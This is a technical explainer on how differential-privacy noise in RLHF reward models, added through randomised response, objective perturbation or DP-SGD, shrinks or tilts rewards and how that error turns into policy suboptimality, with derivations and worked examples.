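# How privacy noise in reward models affects the policies trained on them

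## What is a private reward model, and what is in doubt?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system, usually a language model, on people's judgements of its answers. People pick which of two answers to the same question they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores any answer. They then train the system, called the policy, to produce answers that score well.

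The choices, and often the questions, come from real people. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, point to two known kinds of attack on finished models. Extraction attacks recover pieces of the training text, and membership inference reveals whether a given person's data was in the training set. Differential privacy, the standard mathematical defence, uses random noise to limit how much any one record can affect the outcome of training. A private reward model is a reward model trained under such a limit. The noise makes its scores less exact, and a policy trained on those scores may inherit some of the error.

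### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF usually begins with a language model that developers have already trained on example answers by experts. This model is the reference policy, π₀. A policy assigns a probability π(a|x) to each possible answer a to a prompt x. For each prompt, developers draw two answers from the reference policy and ask a person which is better. Each preference record contains the prompt, the two answers and a label showing which answer the person preferred.

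The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the label to a reward. It assumes that every answer has a true reward r(x, a), which nobody observes directly, and that the chance of a person preferring answer a to answer b is

P(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ turns the difference between two answers' rewards into the probability that one is preferred to the other. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 3 wins about 95%, so the model allows for disagreement and mistakes. If every answer to a prompt gained ten points, the probabilities would stay the same, so preference data cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

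Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood. Among the functions they allow, they pick the function r̂ that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means maximising the sum, over all records, of

log σ(r̂(x, winner) − r̂(x, loser)).

A record adds almost nothing to the sum's shortfall if r̂ scores the winner well above the loser, and a lot if it scores the loser higher. Most of the theory assumes a linear reward, r̂(x, a) = ⟨φ(x, a), θ̂⟩, where φ(x, a) is a list of d numbers that describe the prompt and answer, and θ̂ is a list of d weights. A language model with its last layer removed can supply φ(x, a). Only the weights are learned, so one can measure the reward model's error as a distance between θ̂ and the true weights θ.

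The policy comes next. If developers trained it only to maximise r̂, it could drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, so they charge it for moving away from the reference policy. For any reward r, the quantity to maximise is

V(π; r) = average reward of π's answers − (1/η) × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) over the answers that π gives. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours answers that π₀ rarely gives. A larger η weakens the penalty for moving away from π₀. *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023) uses β for the penalty's weight, 1/η, while *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) uses β for η itself.

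This problem has an exact solution:

π(a|x) = π₀(a|x) × exp(η r(x, a)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with reference probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and rewards 0 and 1. At η = 0.1 the better answer rises only from 30% to 32%. At η = 1 it reaches 54%, and at η = 5 it reaches 98%.

The formula defines the target policy, but computing it directly is infeasible for a language model because Z(x) sums over every possible text. The usual substitute is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that moves the model towards the maximum while keeping each step small. Best-of-N, a simpler method, draws N answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the formula to express the reward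 in terms of the policy, then fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

However developers arrive at a policy, the true reward is the judge of it. Write π_best for the policy that maximises V under the true reward r. The suboptimality gap of any other policy π is

V(π_best; r) − V(π; r).

The learned reward r̂ affects this expression only through the policy it produced. Some papers leave out the KL penalty and compare only average rewards. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) does this for a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer. A guarantee for one kind of gap does not automatically apply to the other.

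### What differential privacy protects

The US standards agency NIST describes differential privacy as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to individuals when their information appears in a dataset. The formal definition concerns a randomised algorithm M, such as the training of a reward model, and two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single entry. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible outputs,

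P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ.

So anything an outsider observes about the finished reward model would have been almost as likely if one record had been different. ε limits how far the probabilities can differ, which is by a factor of 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. δ is a small allowance for failure. It has to be far below one over the number of records, because otherwise an algorithm that published a few complete records at random could meet the definition. A deterministic algorithm can meet the definition only if it ignores the data, so the noise is unavoidable.

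The guarantee concerns how much a person's own entry adds to what an outsider can learn about them. If thousands of comparisons show that patients with tremors like answers with plain numbers, a private reward model can learn this pattern, and an outsider may then guess that a patient who never took part has the same preference. This does not breach the guarantee, because the outsider could have made the guess without that patient's data.

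What a privacy guarantee protects depends on what counts as an entry. In Cho and Sun's example of a sensitive record, a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area writes that they were diagnosed with early-onset Parkinson's disease two years ago. Their neurologist has suggested switching from the drug Azilect to a dopamine agonist, and they ask how often the switch succeeds. One candidate answer calls the switch a common strategy and discusses its risks, while the other advises deciding with the neurologist. A label marks the preferred answer. The record contains no name, but the age, job, region and diagnosis together could be enough to identify someone.

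Under label privacy, D and D′ differ in one label, so an outsider who studies the reward model cannot reliably tell which of the two answers won. Label privacy does not protect the rest of the record, so a model that memorised the engineer's diagnosis word for word could still satisfy the definition. Record privacy lets D and D′ differ in the entire record, so it protects the prompt and both answers as well as the label.

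Which of the two is appropriate depends on whose information needs protection. Ray Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, adopt label privacy because the prompts typically come from an existing public dataset and only the annotator's choice is personal. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) covers a similar case, in which preferences come from survey responses and the sensitive information is mainly in those responses rather than in the text of the questions. Cho and Sun want to protect the user who typed the prompt, and label privacy does not protect prompts.

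Even record-level privacy covers only one record at a time, so its guarantee is weaker for someone who contributes several. When δ = 0, a person who contributes k records has a guarantee of only kε for all of them together. User-level privacy addresses this by treating everything one person contributed as a single entry. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) lists the move from record-level to user-level protection among its future work.

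In the local model, each person adds noise to their label before anyone collects it. The standard tool is randomised response, which reports the true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite label otherwise. At ε = 1, it reports the engineer's true preference 73% of the time and the false one 27%. The ratio of these two probabilities is exactly e^ε, so the definition holds with δ = 0. The company that collects the labels never learns which individual labels are true, and neither does anyone who breaks into its servers. In the central model, the company holds the true labels and adds noise during training. The guarantee then covers only what the company releases, so the engineer has to trust the company with the true label.

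Local protection is stronger at the same ε, but it reduces accuracy more. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues extend their central method from labels to whole records, but note that doing the same with local protection is difficult when the learner works from data already collected and cannot query each person again.

### Where the noise can enter

The pipeline offers three natural places for noise, and randomised response uses the earliest of them, the labels.

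Noise can also be added during reward training. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues use objective perturbation, which adds a random linear term to the loss function once and then minimises the result. DP-SGD is more common for large models. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example, the direction in which the weights should move to fit that example better. DP-SGD shortens any gradient longer than a fixed cap, averages the gradients in a small batch, and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the cap before it updates the weights. The cap limits how much one record can change an update, and the noise masks the remaining influence.

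Developers can also apply DP-SGD to the policy's own weights, whether they train it with PPO or DPO. Wu, Inan and colleagues add noise at every stage. They split the private data into example answers for the initial fine-tuning, preference records for the reward model and prompts without answers for PPO, and run a private form of training on each set.

Two recent proposals fall outside this scheme. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) creates a private synthetic preference dataset, so the noise is added before any reward model exists. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) adds noise later, when a deployed service selects among candidate answers. Where noise does the least damage to the policy is a separate question, but considering privacy alone, adding it during reward training has a convenient property.

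### Why the policy needs no noise of its own

The property is post-processing: anything computed from a private output, without returning to the data, is equally private. The proof takes a few lines. Let M be the private algorithm and f any fixed function of its output. Pick a set S of possible values of f, and let T be the set of outputs that f sends into S. Then f(M(D)) lies in S exactly when M(D) lies in T, so

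P(f(M(D)) ∈ S) = P(M(D) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ T) + δ = e^ε × P(f(M(D′)) ∈ S) + δ.

This is the definition again, with the same ε and δ. If f uses its own randomness, applying it is equivalent to choosing a fixed function at random and applying that. The inequality holds for each fixed function, so it still holds after averaging over them. Local label privacy implies central label privacy for the same reason, because everything that happens after people submit their labels is post-processing.

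Here M is the training of the reward model, and f is everything that comes after it. The closed-form policy needs π₀, η and the reward model. Best-of-N needs a reference policy to draw from and the reward model to rank the draws. PPO needs prompts as well. If none of the inputs other than the reward model depends on the preference records, the records can affect the policy only through the reward model, so the policy has the same (ε, δ) guarantee. Cho and Sun therefore use the whole privacy budget on the reward model and derive the policy from it without adding more noise.

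It also means that even a million queries to a private reward model reveal no more about the preference records than the definition already allows for the model itself. *Privacy Without Regret*, by contrast, describes a service that ranks answers with an ordinary reward model. Each selected answer leaks a little about the comparisons used to train that model, and the leakage builds up over a session with no limit on the total.

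However, post-processing is enough only if the other ingredients of policy training do not draw on private data. Wu, Inan and colleagues rely on post-processing too, and write that PPO can use the private reward model "as if it were a public model". They still add noise during PPO, because its prompts come from another private dataset that the reward model's guarantee does not cover. The same would apply to a reference policy trained on the sensitive conversations. If developers return to the raw comparisons after the reward model is finished, for example to choose among several trained policies, post-processing no longer applies and they must account for a second use of the data. Under basic composition the budgets add, so two (ε, δ) steps on the same records give (2ε, 2δ).

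Post-processing guarantees the policy's privacy but not its quality. The noise is now a fixed part of the reward model, and policy training optimises the resulting reward function, including any errors the noise caused.

### The open question

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error that label privacy adds to the reward estimate, under both the local and the central model of privacy. Their simulations, on synthetic data with between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, also measured error in the estimate, as the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones. They remark briefly on what their bounds would imply for two kinds of policy, but they trained no policies. In their closing section, they say an important direction for future work is to "empirically evaluate the performance of a downstream policy" trained on the private estimate, under different notions of privacy. Wu, Thareja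 and colleagues later likewise described the work as concerned with parameter error and not with suboptimality gaps.

Whether a reward model with nearly correct weights also gives nearly correct scores, and so produces a nearly correct policy, depends first on how the error in the weights is measured. One of the distances that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues bound weights each direction of error by how often the data covers it. Up to a small correction term, the square of this distance is the average squared error in the predicted reward difference over the pairs in the dataset. A reward model can therefore have a small error by this measure and still be badly wrong about answers that are rare in the dataset.

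A prompt might have three answers, A, B and C, with 10,000 comparisons of A with B in the dataset but only one of A with C. If C is a poor answer, it might have a 10% chance of winning that comparison. Randomised response at ε = 1 raises the chance that the dataset shows a win for C to about 32%. If the dataset does show a win, there is no other evidence about C, so maximum likelihood pushes its score to the top of the permitted range. If this makes the predicted difference between A and C wrong by 4 points, the error averaged in the way just described, over all 10,001 pairs, is only 0.04, but a policy that gives the top-scoring answer now gives C every time.

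Zhu and colleagues proved that this kind of failure can persist however much data there is, even without privacy noise. In their example, which has four possible answers, the weighted error shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but the policy that trusts the best estimate falls short of the optimum by at least 0.1 on average for every sample size above one. A pessimistic policy does approach the optimum on the same problem. It starts from the same reward estimate but ranks answers by a cautious lower value, which marks down those with little data behind them.

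Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also bound the unweighted distance between the weights. When that distance is small, every score is accurate, including those of rare answers. But this bound requires comparisons that cover every direction of the feature space, and it loosens as that coverage decreases. It also assumes a linear model. When developers train a whole neural network as the reward model, two very different sets of weights can compute the same scores, so the distance between weights is a poor measure of how much the scores differ.

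A large parameter error does not always do harm. If noise doubled every weight, θ̂ would be far from θ, but the ranking of the answers would not change, so best-of-N would return the same ones. The closed-form policy would change, however, because doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling η.

Finally, the parameter error alone cannot determine how much the policy will change, because the change also depends on η, which developers are free to choose after the reward model is finished. In the closed-form solution, an error of e in one answer's score multiplies that answer's weight, before normalisation, by exp(ηe). A score that is half a point too high multiplies the weight by about 1.6 at η = 1 and about 150 at η = 10, even if the privacy noise is the same.

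## How much error does privacy add to the reward model?

The amount of error depends mainly on where the noise enters. Flipping labels before anyone collects them reduces accuracy far more than adding noise once during training, and the two methods can distort the reward in different ways.

### Randomised response

Randomised response reports each true label with probability q = e^ε/(1+e^ε) and flips it otherwise. The company that collects the reports knows q.

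If one answer truly beats another with probability p, it wins in the reports with probability

p̃ = qp + (1−q)(1−p) = ½ + s(p − ½), where s = 2q − 1 = (e^ε−1)/(e^ε+1).

Randomised response therefore moves every preference probability towards one half, leaving only a fraction s of its original distance. The company can recover p by dividing the remaining distance by s, but this also multiplies the random error in the data by 1/s. Because random error falls with the square root of the number of labels, n noisy labels give about the same precision as s²n true ones.

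| ε | True labels kept | Value of 1,000 noisy labels, in true labels | Error multiplied by (1/s) | A true reward difference of 2.20 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 60 | 4.1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 73% | 214 | 2.2 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 88% | 580 | 1.3 | 1.42 |

These sample sizes apply to evenly matched answers. The loss is greater for lopsided pairs, because their true labels vary little and the flips add a lot of variation. If one answer wins 90% of the time, 1,000 noisy labels at ε = 1 give only as much information as about 89 true ones.

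At the same ε, privacy noise also makes more labels wrong when people pick the best of several answers rather than the better of two. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues extend randomised response to a choice among K answers, and their version reports the true choice with probability e^ε/(e^ε+K−1). At ε = 1, that probability is 73% for two answers, 48% for four and 23% for ten.

### Fitting flipped labels without correction

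The last column of the table shows what happens if developers treat the reports as true labels. An answer that wins 90% of the time has a reward lead of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. At ε = 1 it wins in only about 68% of the reports, so the maximum likelihood estimate converges to a lead of 0.78. The better answer still ranks higher, but more data does not correct the error in its lead.

Privacy noise shrinks large leads proportionally more than small ones. At ε = 1, a very small lead keeps about 46% of its size, a lead of 2.20 keeps 35%, and a lead of 4.60, which corresponds to winning 99% of the time, keeps 21%. No lead can appear larger than ε, because no answer can win more than a share q of the reports, and log(q/(1−q)) = ε.

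Because the differences shrink unevenly, they no longer add up, which can change the order of answers that nobody compared directly. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have true rewards 0, 1.4, 2.8 and 3, and people compare only A with B, B with C, and A with D. At ε = 1, an uncorrected model with unlimited data puts B 0.57 above A and C another 0.57 above B, but D only 0.89 above A, so it ranks C above D even though D is better.

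### Two ways to remove the bias

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues remove the bias by changing the loss function. Let h be the predicted reward of the reported winner minus that of the reported loser. Ordinary training maximises the sum of log σ(h) over all records. Their corrected version maximises the sum of

q log σ(h) − (1−q) log σ(−h).

To see why this works, take one record and write u for the log-probability that the model gives to the true label, and v for the log-probability that it gives to the opposite label. With probability q the report is true, and the record contributes qu − (1−q)v. With probability 1−q the report is false, and it contributes qv − (1−q)u. The average contribution is

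q[qu − (1−q)v] + (1−q)[qv − (1−q)u] = [q² − (1−q)²]u = su.

The terms in v cancel, leaving the ordinary log-likelihood of the true label multiplied by s. Since s is a positive constant, it does not move the maximum. So, on average over the flips, the corrected loss has the same best fit as the true labels.

The same expression also equals s log σ(h) + (1−q)h. The (1−q)h term favours wider margins, which offsets the shrinkage. For a single pair, the correction amounts to subtracting 1−q from the reported share of wins and dividing the result by s. At ε = 1, a reported share of 0.685 becomes (0.685 − 0.269)/0.462 = 0.90, the true probability.

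In a small sample, the corrected probability can exceed 1. At ε = 1, an answer that always wins before noise is added is expected to win 73% of the reports, but an answer might by chance win 75%. The fit then makes the reward difference as large as it can. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues keep the difference finite by limiting the length of the weight vector.

The other way is to keep maximum likelihood but build the flips into the model. Each report then has the probability qσ(h) + (1−q)σ(−h), and developers choose the weights that make the reports most probable. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues analysed this method first, but their proof worked only when ε was larger than the largest reward difference the model allowed. If rewards could differ by 3, for example, the proof did not cover ε = 1. With a smaller ε, the function they needed to minimise might not curve upwards everywhere, which is why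 they designed the corrected loss.

Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, later proved that this likelihood also achieves a near-optimal error rate at every ε. Developers therefore have to account for the flips, but they do not need a special loss to do so. Weng and colleagues also note that their privacy results apply to labels that flip at random for other reasons. In that case, developers would have to know or estimate the flip rate, whereas randomised response fixes it in advance.

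### The error that remains after correction

Correction removes the bias but not the random error. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues bound this error for linear rewards, assuming that no feature vector is longer than L and no weight vector longer than B. Under local label privacy, the coverage-weighted distance between the estimated and true weights is, with high probability, at most of the order of

(1/γ) × (1/s) × √(d/n),

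plus a small correction term. Here d is the number of weights, and γ is a constant that depends on the range of the rewards. Without privacy the bound is the same except for the factor 1/s, so privacy multiplies the whole error. The factor is 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1, however large the dataset.

They also prove a lower bound. For large n, every estimator with local label privacy has, in the worst case, an average squared error of at least the order of

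d/n + d/((e^ε−1)²n).

The first term is the error from learning from a finite sample, and the second is the error that privacy adds. The upper and lower bounds depend on n, d and ε in the same way, so no local method could improve much on these rates.

The constant 1/γ separates the two bounds. It equals 2 + e^D + e^(−D), where D = 2LB is the largest reward difference the assumptions allow. It is about 10 when D = 2, 57 when D = 4 and 3,000 when D = 8. The sigmoid is nearly flat at large differences, so labels carry little information about their exact size. An answer whose reward is higher by 4 wins 98.2% of comparisons and one whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3%, so telling these cases apart takes many labels.

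This constant also appears without privacy, and it describes the worst case. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis might reduce the exponential dependence. For now, the bounds are a better guide to how the error changes with n and ε than to its size in a given system.

For the unweighted distance, the bound also has the factor 1/s and falls as 1/√n, but it additionally depends on κ, a measure of how well the data covers the least-covered direction of the feature space. The proof is for a practical algorithm that goes through the data once and updates the weights after each record. With the best possible coverage, the error is √d times larger than in the weighted distance.

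### Adding the noise once

In the central model, the company can fit the true labels and add noise only to the fitting procedure. With objective perturbation, it finds the weights θ that minimise

(the ordinary loss, summed over all records) + (β/2)‖θ‖² + ⟨w, θ⟩.

The middle term keeps the weights from growing too large. The company draws the vector w once, as d random Gaussian numbers, each with standard deviation L√(8 log(2/δ) + 4ε)/ε. The last term tilts the loss function in a random direction, which moves its minimum.

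The amount of noise does not depend on n. Changing one label changes the gradient of the summed loss by at most 2L, and w only has to hide that change. But the summed loss gets steeper around its minimum in proportion to n, so the same noise moves the minimum less as the dataset grows.

For ε up to 1, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues bound the unweighted error, up to logarithmic factors, by the order of

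(L/κγ) × [1/√n + √(d log(1/δ))/(nε)].

The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second is the error that privacy adds. With a hundred times as much data, sampling error falls by a factor of ten and the privacy term by a factor of a hundred. Under local privacy, both fall by a factor of ten, because each label is independently subject to a random flip, and these flips average out at the same rate as the annotators' inconsistency. Privacy's share of the error therefore does not shrink as the data grows.

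There are some qualifications to the central result:

- The 1/(nε) rate assumes that the comparisons cover every direction of the feature space. In the coverage-weighted distance, their upper bound has a privacy term that falls only as 1/√(nε), although their lower bound would allow 1/(nε).
- Even in the unweighted distance, the upper and lower bounds differ by about a factor of d when the reward range is small. The authors leave closing this gap as an open question.
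- Protecting whole records takes more noise than protecting labels. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, their formulas require about four times as much.
- The privacy proof covers only the exact minimum of the perturbed loss. An optimiser that stops close to the minimum needs some additional noise in its output.

Their simulations matched the predicted order of the methods. They drew true weights and answer features from Gaussian distributions with d = 3, 5 or 10, generated between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, and ran each sample size 100 times, with ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. In their plots, which are for d = 5, the error fell for every method as n grew. It was smallest without privacy, larger with central noise and largest with randomised response.

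The simulations probably make the central method look somewhat better than it is. They use δ = 0.001, which is at least one over the number of records in every dataset and therefore too large for a meaningful privacy guarantee. At ε = 1, a δ of one in a million would require about a third more noise. The simulations also use stochastic gradient descent, which finds the minimum only approximately.

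### DP-SGD on a linear reward

DP-SGD, which adds noise at each training step, does not need an exact minimum. Cho and Sun analyse it for a common design in which developers freeze a language model and train only a linear layer, or head, on top of it to produce the reward. For one record, the gradient of the loss is

−α × (φ(x, winner) − φ(x, loser)),

where α is the probability that the current reward model gives to the choice the person did not make. Since α is at most 1 and each feature vector has length at most L, no gradient is longer than 2L. If developers set the cap at 2L, DP-SGD never has to shorten a gradient, and the only distortion is random noise with an average of zero.

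A lower cap biases the average gradient. Suppose nine records have gradients of −1 for one weight and a tenth has a gradient of +10. Their average is +0.1. A cap of 2 reduces the +10 to +2, which changes the average to −0.7, so the update moves the weight in the wrong direction. Collecting more records of the same kind does not correct this, because they are clipped in the same way.

But the noise is proportional to the cap, so a cap of 2L adds enough noise to hide the longest possible gradient. That noise stays the same even once the reward model predicts most choices well, when α is small and most gradients are much shorter than 2L. Developers may choose a lower cap, accepting some clipping bias in return for less noise.

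Cho and Sun show that, with the cap at 2L, the loss of the private fit exceeds the minimum by an average of order d/(n²ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Their proof relies on the loss curving upwards in every direction, which again requires coverage. The curvature also implies that the private weights differ from the non-private ones by about √d/(nε), the same dependence on n, d and ε as with objective perturbation. They note that without this curvature, the excess loss would typically fall only as 1/n.

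The squared sampling error is of the order of d/n, so the squared error from privacy falls below it once n exceeds about 1/ε², which is 100 comparisons at ε = 0.1 and 10,000 at ε = 0.01. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so the thresholds in practice may be considerably higher. They also apply only to a linear head, because neither the limit on gradients nor the curvature is guaranteed when developers train the whole network.

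### When each person gives many labels

All these bounds apply to protecting one record at a time. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study how to protect all m labels from one person. With randomised response, the m labels must share the privacy budget ε, so each gets only ε/m.

When a fixed privacy budget is split across each person's labels, collecting more labels per person makes the estimate worse. At ε = 1, one label from each of 1,000 people is as informative as about 214 labels without privacy noise. Ten labels from each, protected at ε = 0.1 per label, are only as informative as about 25. Zhang and colleagues find that, when the number of labels per person (m) is large, the error of randomised response grows with √m, whereas their lower bound on the error of user-level methods falls as m increases.

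They propose a version of DP-SGD that benefits from the extra labels. It first averages the gradients from each person's records. An average over m records varies less than a single gradient, so most people's averages lie within a distance of about 1/√m of each other. The algorithm checks this, removes outliers, and adds noise in proportion to that distance rather than to a fixed cap. The error bound falls as 1/(√m nε), where n is now the number of people, but is still about d times larger than the lower bound.

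On a dataset of Reddit summaries, the method's advantage over ordinary user-level DP-SGD varies. At ε = 3 with ten labels per person, its noise level is 0.175, compared with 0.809 for the ordinary method. At ε = 1 with 50 labels per person, the advantage disappears, with noise levels of 2.429 and 2.402 respectively. Noise rises with the number of labels per person here because the total number of labels is fixed, so each batch includes fewer people. The method also assumes that everyone's choices follow the same reward. If tastes differ, the labels it removes as outliers may come from people with unusual preferences.

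### Shrinkage and tilt

Privacy noise can therefore leave two different errors in a reward model. One comes from uncorrected label flips, which shrink reward differences by a predictable amount. More data does not reduce this error, but with enough labels, the better answer in each directly compared pair still gets the higher reward. Developers know the flip rate, so they can correct the error.

The reward weights still contain a random error after correction, or after central noise. The error shrinks with more data, but nobody can subtract it because its direction is unknown. Suppose the correct weight for citing a source is 1.0 and noise makes it 1.4. The reward model then overrates answers that cite sources on every prompt, and may rank them above slightly better answers that do not. Averaging over many prompts does not remove the error, since all of them use the same weights.

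The tilt is largest where data is sparsest, and sparse data increases the effect of central noise more than that of label flips. In Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds on the unweighted distance, the error of the corrected label fit scales with one over the square root of coverage in the least-covered direction, while the central privacy term scales with one over coverage. If coverage in that direction is a hundred times lower, the label-fit error grows tenfold and the central privacy term a hundredfold. Central noise is usually much smaller overall, but a larger share of it falls on the kinds of answers that people rarely compared.

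## How does reward error turn into a worse policy?

Policy training works the same way whatever made the reward model inexact. Privacy noise, a small sample and careless annotators can all put the same wrong score on the same answer, and the effect on the policy is then the same too. The damage can therefore be worked out for any imperfect reward, private or not. Write the error as

Δ(x, a) = r̂(x, a) − r(x, a),

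so that Δ is positive when the reward model overrates an answer and negative when it underrates one.

### Without a KL penalty

Suppose developers train the policy only to score well. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest average learned reward and π_best the policy with the highest average true reward. Write E_π for an average over prompts and over the answers that π gives. Adding and subtracting the learned reward splits the loss into three parts:

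E_best[r] − E_π̂[r] = E_best[r − r̂] + (E_best[r̂] − E_π̂[r̂]) + E_π̂[r̂ − r].

The middle part cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher average learned reward than the trained policy π̂. So the loss is at most the average amount by which the learned reward underrates the best policy's answers, plus the average amount by which it overrates the trained policy's answers. If no score is wrong by more than 0.1, the policy loses at most 0.2. The loss can come close to that limit. For example, if an answer worth 1.00 scores 0.90 and an answer worth 0.81 scores 0.91, the policy picks the second and loses 0.19.

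Overrating is harder to control than underrating because training favors overrated answers. For 100 equally good answers whose scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.25 too high on average. Another answer to the same prompt that was truly better by 0.1 would usually score below the highest of the 100.

A reward error does no harm if it is the same for every answer to a prompt. If the reward model overrates every answer by two points, the underrating term falls by two and the overrating term rises by two, so they cancel. The shift also cancels with a KL penalty, because it multiplies every numerator in the closed-form policy and Z(x) by the same factor. Wu, Thareja and colleagues therefore ignore any shift that depends only on the prompt, which preference data cannot reveal anyway. The harm depends on how much the error varies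 between answers to the same prompt.

The bound can also overstate the loss. If the best answer leads the runner-up by more than twice the largest error, it keeps the top score and the policy loses nothing. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) uses this to prove that the expected loss from picking the top-scoring answer shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the comparisons come from the reference policy, that the true reward is among the candidates, and that the candidates form a compact set (roughly, a finite number of them can closely approximate all the others). It also assumes that under every candidate reward, the best answer to every prompt leads by at least a fixed margin. That last condition is hard to believe for open-ended text, where a good answer usually has a paraphrase that is almost exactly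 as good.

### With a KL penalty

When developers charge for moving away from the reference policy, the loss has an exact formula. From here on, π_best is again the policy that maximises the penalised value V under the true reward. Its closed form can be rearranged to give the reward:

r(x, a) = (1/η) × [log(π_best(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) + log Z(x)].

Substituting this into V(π; r) turns the average reward and the penalty into a single divergence. For each prompt,

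V(π; r) = (1/η) log Z(x) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_best).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero for π_best. The suboptimality gap is therefore

V(π_best; r) − V(π̂; r) = (1/η) KL(π̂ ‖ π_best),

averaged over prompts. Kang gives this identity for policies in closed form, but the derivation never uses the way developers arrived at π̂. It holds equally for a policy that PPO has only partly trained.

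In the earlier two-answer prompt, a true lead of 1 raises the probability of the better answer from 30% to 54% at η = 1. If the reward model estimates the lead as 0.5, the trained policy gives that answer 41% of the time, and the gap is 0.031. No policy can gain more than 0.116 over the reference here, so the error loses about 27% of the attainable gain. (Uncorrected randomised response at ε = 1 would do slightly worse, because it shrinks a lead of 1 to 0.43.) If the estimate is 0.75, the error is half as large and the gap falls to about a quarter of its size, 0.008, which is 7% of the attainable gain.

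To see why the loss is quadratic, change the reward gradually from the true one to the learned one. Let r_t = r + tΔ, with t running from 0 to 1, and let ρ_t be the closed-form policy for r_t. Then ρ_t equals π_best at t = 0 and the trained policy at t = 1. Its true value is

V(ρ_t; r) = V(ρ_t; r_t) − t × E_ρt[Δ].

As t increases, the first term on the right changes at the rate E_ρt[Δ]. The change in the policy itself contributes nothing to this rate, because ρ_t already maximises V for r_t. The second term changes at the rate −E_ρt[Δ] − t × (the rate of change of E_ρt[Δ]). The two copies of E_ρt[Δ] cancel. What remains depends on how fast the average error rises as the policy moves towards overrated answers, and that rate is η times the variance of Δ under ρ_t. Adding up the losses along the way gives

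gap = η × ∫₀¹ t × Var_ρt(Δ) dt,

where the variance is taken over answers to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. The factor t is there because the best policy sits at the top of a smooth hill. The first small step away from it costs almost nothing, and each further step costs more.

Cho and Sun derive the rate of loss this way and conclude that the gap is at most η times the average squared error under one of the intermediate policies. Their argument follows *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024), which first expressed the gap using a function of the true and learned rewards.

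The linear bound still holds with a penalty, because the penalty terms cancel in the three-part split. So if no score is wrong by more than m, the gap is at most the smaller of 2m and ηm²/2. With m = 0.1 and η = 1, the linear bound is 0.2 and the quadratic bound is 0.005, which is forty times tighter. With η = 100, the quadratic bound rises to 0.5, so the linear bound is tighter. The quadratic bound is tighter only when m is below 4/η, and as the penalty disappears, only the linear bound is left.

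The squared error of a reward estimate typically falls as 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, so the penalised gap can fall as 1/n too, whereas the unpenalised loss generally falls as 1/√n. At these rates, developers need ten times as many comparisons to cut the penalised gap to a tenth of its size, and a hundred times as many to do the same for the unpenalised loss.

But the faster rate comes partly from an easier target. In the two-answer example, the best penalised policy at η = 1 gives the worse answer 46% of the time, so its penalised gap is zero even though it is not optimal for answer quality alone.

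### An example with an exact answer

Suppose the reference policy's answers have d features, φ, that are independent and Gaussian, each with mean zero and variance one. The true reward is θ·φ, but the reward model has learned (θ + z)·φ, where z is the error in its weights.

The closed-form policy multiplies the reference density by exp(η θ·φ). For a Gaussian, this moves the centre and leaves the spread alone, so under the best penalised policy the features have mean ηθ. Under the trained policy they have mean η(θ + z). The divergence between two standard Gaussians is half the squared distance between their centres, which here is η²|z|²/2. Dividing by η gives

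gap = (η/2)|z|².

The same calculation for the reference policy, which has its centre at zero, gives the most that training could gain:

attainable gain = (η/2)|θ|².

The trained policy therefore improves on the reference by (η/2)(|θ|² − |z|²), so it is worse than the reference when |z| exceeds |θ|. This threshold does not depend on η, because a stronger penalty reduces the loss and the attainable gain in the same proportion.

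Let |θ| = 1 and d = 20, and let z be independent random noise with the same standard deviation in every weight.

| Noise in each weight | Average squared length of z | Share of the attainable gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% |
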